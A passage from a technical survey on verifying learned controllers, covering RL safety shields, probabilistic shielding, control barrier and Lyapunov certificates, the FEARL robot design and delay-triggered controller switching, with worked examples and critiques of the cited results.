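- For computer code, it fails if it matches a pattern from a list of insecure practices.
- For toxic language, it fails if a trained classifier gives it, or any beginning of it, a score of at least 0.5.

The list of addresses is objective but covers only the addresses on it. The limits for toxic language are proven for the classifier's scores, much as a proof of local robustness concerns changes to pixels and not what a picture shows. If the classifier misses an insult, that response counts as acceptable in the proof.

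Checking truthfulness requires a judge that can evaluate any claim the model might make. Wadhwa and colleagues' method can use another language model as the judge, as long as it always gives the same verdict on the same text. But if the method proves that the judge would reject at most 1% of an agent's answers, and the judge misses half of all false ones, up to 2% of the answers could be false. People have to estimate how many the judge misses by checking a sample of answers whose truth they can establish another way.

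## Shields, certificates and small verified modules

When a network is too large to verify, an engineer can still prove something about a smaller component between the network and the machine. A shield is one such component. It lets the network's proposed action through only if there is a proof that the action cannot lead to a violation in a model of the environment. The monitors for language-model agents sit in the same place but act on estimated risks.

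### A shield for nine cells

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes the shield before the policy starts learning. It treats safety as a game in which the controller chooses actions and the environment can respond in any way the model allows.

Take a robot on a 3 × 3 grid that moves north, south, east or west, and stays put if it runs into the outer wall. The bottom right cell is a hole. The cell to its left is a sheet of sloping ice, and a robot that enters it slides into the hole whatever it does next. The calculation goes as follows:

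1. Start with the cells that satisfy the safety rule. Here these are the eight cells other than the hole.
2. Remove every cell where each available action could lead out of the set. This removes the ice.
3. Repeat until nothing more drops out. Seven cells remain.
4. In each remaining cell, allow only the actions that are certain to lead to a remaining cell.

In the centre cell, the shield blocks "south" and allows the other three moves. The robot never touches the ice, although the rule mentions only the hole.

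The shield can give the policy a list of allowed actions or replace an unsafe action after the policy chooses it. With replacement, the policy may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

Alshiekh and colleagues' 9 × 9 grid has four bombs, and the robot may not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row, so each state also records how long the robot has been on a bomb. Computing the shield for this grid took two seconds. Another shield controls the valve of a 100-litre water tank. Once opened, the valve has to stay open for three seconds and can let in 2 litres per second, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

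The policy can be any size, because the calculation doesn't involve it. Only the environment model has to be small enough to search. The environment assumption still applies, so the guarantee no longer holds if the environment does something the model excludes. The correctness assumption also still applies. In a test on a submarine video game, the policy saw only the screen, but the shield took the depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator.

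### Shields that allow some risk

Often no useful action is completely safe. The robot at A slips with probability 0.1 on the short route and may then fall into the pit, so a shield of this kind would block that route.

Some probabilistic shields compare an action's risk with that of the safest action in the same state. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) points out that this rule gives no overall guarantee, because even the safest action may be very dangerous. The paper applies the same risk limit λ to every action and proves that the probability of an accident within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, provided the shield always leaves some action available. With λ = 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is 9.5%.

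*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can enforce an overall limit on risk without interfering with some policies that already meet it. Suppose a robot ends up in one of two rooms with equal probability, and each room has a safe exit and an exit that always causes an accident. The probability of an accident must not exceed 0.5. A policy that takes the dangerous exit only in the first room meets this limit, and so does one that takes it only in the second. A shield that doesn't interfere with either policy has to allow the dangerous exit in both rooms. A third policy can then take it in both, which makes an accident certain.

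*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shield that resolves the conflict by requiring more information from the agent, which has to divide its remaining risk among the possible next states. It could assign a risk of 1 to the first room and 0 to the second, which averages 0.5. The shield then allows the dangerous exit only in the first room.

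The shield also works when the transition probabilities are known only as ranges estimated from data. The guarantee then holds at a chosen confidence level, and the shield becomes less restrictive as more data comes in.

Most demonstrations still use small problems. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automatically builds the model and the shield for grid worlds. In continuous control, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns the equations of motion from data and switches to a backup controller when the policy's action might be unsafe. This method kept a pole balanced on a cart with full reward. It was also perfectly safe on a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables, but the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot.

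### When the shield has the wrong state

Suppose the robot on the grid is in the centre cell, but its camera places it one cell further north. "South" is safe from that northern cell, so the shield allows it, and the robot moves from the centre onto the ice.

Scarbro and colleagues deal with this by having the perception network return a set of possible states instead of one. They use labelled images to make the set large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. If the set contains both cells, the shield blocks "south". Sometimes no action is safe in every state, and the system has to stop or hand control to a person.

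The 95% applies to images like those used for calibration, but a new policy can take the system to different places. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, therefore estimate a separate range of error rates for each true state. Their shield tracks every probability distribution over states that fits these ranges and the readings so far. The guarantee still holds if the policy changes, but not if the error rates move outside the ranges, as they might in fog. The version with a proof was too slow for the largest models they tested.

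### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

For continuous systems, a formula can take the place of a list of safe states. Let a system with state x and control u move according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where ẋ is the rate of change of x. The engineer chooses a function h that is at least 0 in the safe set and negative outside it. In one dimension, the definition in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) makes h a control barrier function if every state has some control u with

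h′(x)(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The first term is the rate at which h changes. At the edge of the safe set α(h(x)) is 0, so h cannot fall any further and the system stays inside.

Suppose a robot is at x metres on a track with a wall at 10 metres, and u is its speed. Then f is 0, g is 1 and h(x) = 10 − x. With α(h) = h, the condition becomes u ≤ 10 − x. The robot may drive at up to 4 m/s at 4 metres from the wall and up to 1 m/s at 1 metre. A filter can take any speed a policy proposes and output the closest one that meets the condition, which makes it a shield for continuous actions.

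A Lyapunov function shows that a system settles at a target, here x = 0. If the system with its controller moves according to ẋ = F(x), the function V has to satisfy

V(0) = 0, and for every other x, V(x) > 0 and V′(x)F(x) < 0

If V also grows without limit as x moves away from 0, the system approaches the target from any starting point. For ẋ = −x, V(x) = x² works, because V′(x)F(x) = 2x × (−x) = −2x².

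This argument can replace a long calculation. In the earlier example where each step halves the position x, interval arithmetic overestimated the range more with every step. But each step cuts x² to a quarter of its value, and this is true for every starting point and any number of steps.

A certificate therefore removes the need to build a state graph or follow trajectories, but the inequality must hold in every state and the equations of motion must be right. The filter also needs the true position. If the sensor overstates the distance to the wall by half a metre, the filter allows a speed of 0.5 m/s when the robot touches the wall.

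The remedy is to subtract the largest possible sensor error from the distance. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) tested a method of this kind on a Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera. This requires knowing the largest possible error. For learned perception, *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) derives that error from how densely the training data cover the states.

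### Certificates that are networks

Researchers may be unable to write down a suitable h or V for a complicated system, so they train a network to represent it. Training checks the inequalities only at sampled states.

Suppose a learned controller returns −x everywhere except between 1.00 and 1.01, where it returns 0. A robot that starts anywhere above 1.01 stops at 1.01 and never reaches the target at 0. With V(x) = x², the Lyapunov condition fails only in that gap. Testing the condition at 1,000 random points between −10 and 10 has a 61% chance of missing the gap.

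A verifier therefore has to prove the inequalities for every state in the region of interest. If both the controller and V are networks, it has to bound an expression that combines the controller's output, the slope of V and the equations of motion. Bound propagation can do this for small networks, but it faces the same size limits as in other network verification problems.

### A small module on a large robot model

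*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) presents FEARL, a design that divides a robot's policy in two. A large pretrained model summarises camera images and instructions in 12 to 128 numbers between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 units receives this summary and readings from safety sensors, such as laser distances, and chooses the action.

The engineers verify only the small network. A typical rule forbids "forward" when the obstacle ahead is within 0.2 metres, and the network must obey it for every possible summary from the large model. An error in the summary therefore can't cause a violation in the verified region. A shield checks the action only outside that region.

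| Task | Large model | Verified share | Time | Violations without shield | Success without and with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D playground | language and vision models | 99.4% | 23 s | 0% | 100%, 100% |
| Indoor navigation | language and vision models | 78.9% | 25 min | 1.3% | 73.1%, 71.3% |
| Indoor navigation | SmolVLA, about 256 million parameters | 91.2% | 45 min | 2.7% | 80.1%, 68.2% |
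| Outdoor navigation | vision model | 82.7% | 55 min | 1.6% | 89.6%, 87.2% |

With the shield, there were no violations in any of these tests, and it replaced at most 1.13% of actions. SmolVLA's success rate fell by almost 12 percentage points, though Corsi and colleagues describe the loss of performance as small.

The verification is also statistical. The verifier, ε-ProVe, finds safe regions by random sampling and is configured to limit the unsafe share of the verified volume to 0.5%, with 99.99% confidence. A robot could still spend much of its time in the unsafe part, because the limit applies to volume, not time.

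It is unclear whether the verified shares are percentages of the whole input domain, as Corsi and colleagues say, or only of the part where a rule applies. As written, each indoor rule applies only when two or three neighbouring laser readings are all 0.2 metres or less. If every distance from 0 to 3 metres is equally likely, the rules together cover about 1% of possible scans. Every action is allowed on the rest, so even an untrained module should be safe on about 99% of the domain.

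The rules can also conflict. The robot can turn left, turn right or drive forward. A close obstacle on the far left rules out "left" and "forward", and one on the far right rules out "right" and "forward". In a narrow gap both rules apply, so the shield has no permitted action to substitute.

On a physical robot, Corsi and colleagues ran 18 episodes with the shield and had no collisions. Without the shield, 27.8% of episodes ended in a collision. The success rate was 61.1% in both cases. This is encouraging, but 18 episodes without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15%.

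The design removes the state assumption for the large model and needs no model of camera images, but it relies on the safety sensors. When the position tracker failed in one indoor trial, the robot still avoided obstacles because the shield used only the laser. In the outdoor task, however, the safety reading is the robot's position, so a similar failure could defeat the shield. If a laser ray returns no valid reading, the software treats the way as clear for 3 metres. A glass door that reflects the beam away could therefore look like open space, and the robot could drive into it without breaking any verified rule.

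### Switching to a simpler controller

A correct reading can also arrive too late. Su, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking*, trained a driving policy in a simulator that pauses for each decision, then let the traffic keep moving while the policy responded. A constant delay of 0.2 seconds raised the probability of leaving the lane from 0.01% to 23%.

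A switch hands control to one of two rule-based controllers if no observation arrives within 0.1 or 0.2 seconds. It is designed as a timed automaton, a state graph with clocks. Replacing the clock conditions with probabilities converts the automaton into a Markov decision process. A model checker then searches for the mix of settings that best balances the risk of collision, the distance to other cars, lane departures and the penalty for using the rule-based controllers.

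The table shows the results in simulation with random delays. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit another vehicle if neither changed course. It is below the listed value 10% of the time.

| Average delay | Time to collision without and with switch | Lane departures without and with switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 17.6 s, 17.3 s | 0.6%, 4.1% |
| 0.2 s | 14.5 s, 23.7 s | 11.5%, 17.2% |
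| 0.3 s | 12.7 s, 37.7 s | 28.5%, 35.7% |

At longer delays, the switch keeps the car much further from a collision, but the car leaves its lane more often. At a delay of 0.1 seconds, the car does slightly worse on both measures with the switch than without it. The simpler controllers use only the distance and time to other vehicles, which probably explains the lane departures.

For a delay of 0.2 seconds, the model predicted a lane departure rate of 17.2%, the same as in the simulation. But many of the model's probabilities came from the same simulator, and the others from an assumed distribution of delays. The method measures how the driving network behaves instead of analysing the network itself, so its results depend on those measurements applying to real roads. The clock also detects only late readings, so a wrong reading that arrives on time still reaches the driving policy.

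### A smaller burden

In their survey of policy verification, Marzari and colleagues conclude that methods based on certificates "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". Learned certificates need verification themselves, and the methods add assumptions about the system. They also note that shields have worked mainly on small, discrete problems.

Alshiekh and colleagues accept that a shield needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe, and say this is unavoidable when whether an action is safe depends on the state of the environment. They argue that building the model is worth the effort because their shielded policies performed at least as well as unshielded ones and usually learned faster.

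A small module with a simple sensor also leaves less to check. Verifying FEARL's small module took less than an hour, while no current tool can verify the 256-million-parameter model behind it. An engineer can also test a laser scanner against a tape measure and put a glass door in front of it, which is far easier than testing a model of every image a camera might deliver. This approach works as long as the safety rule concerns something a simple sensor measures. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a robot that shouldn't put a glass cup near the edge of a table. The robot has to recognise the cup to follow that rule, and the small module has no sensor for that.
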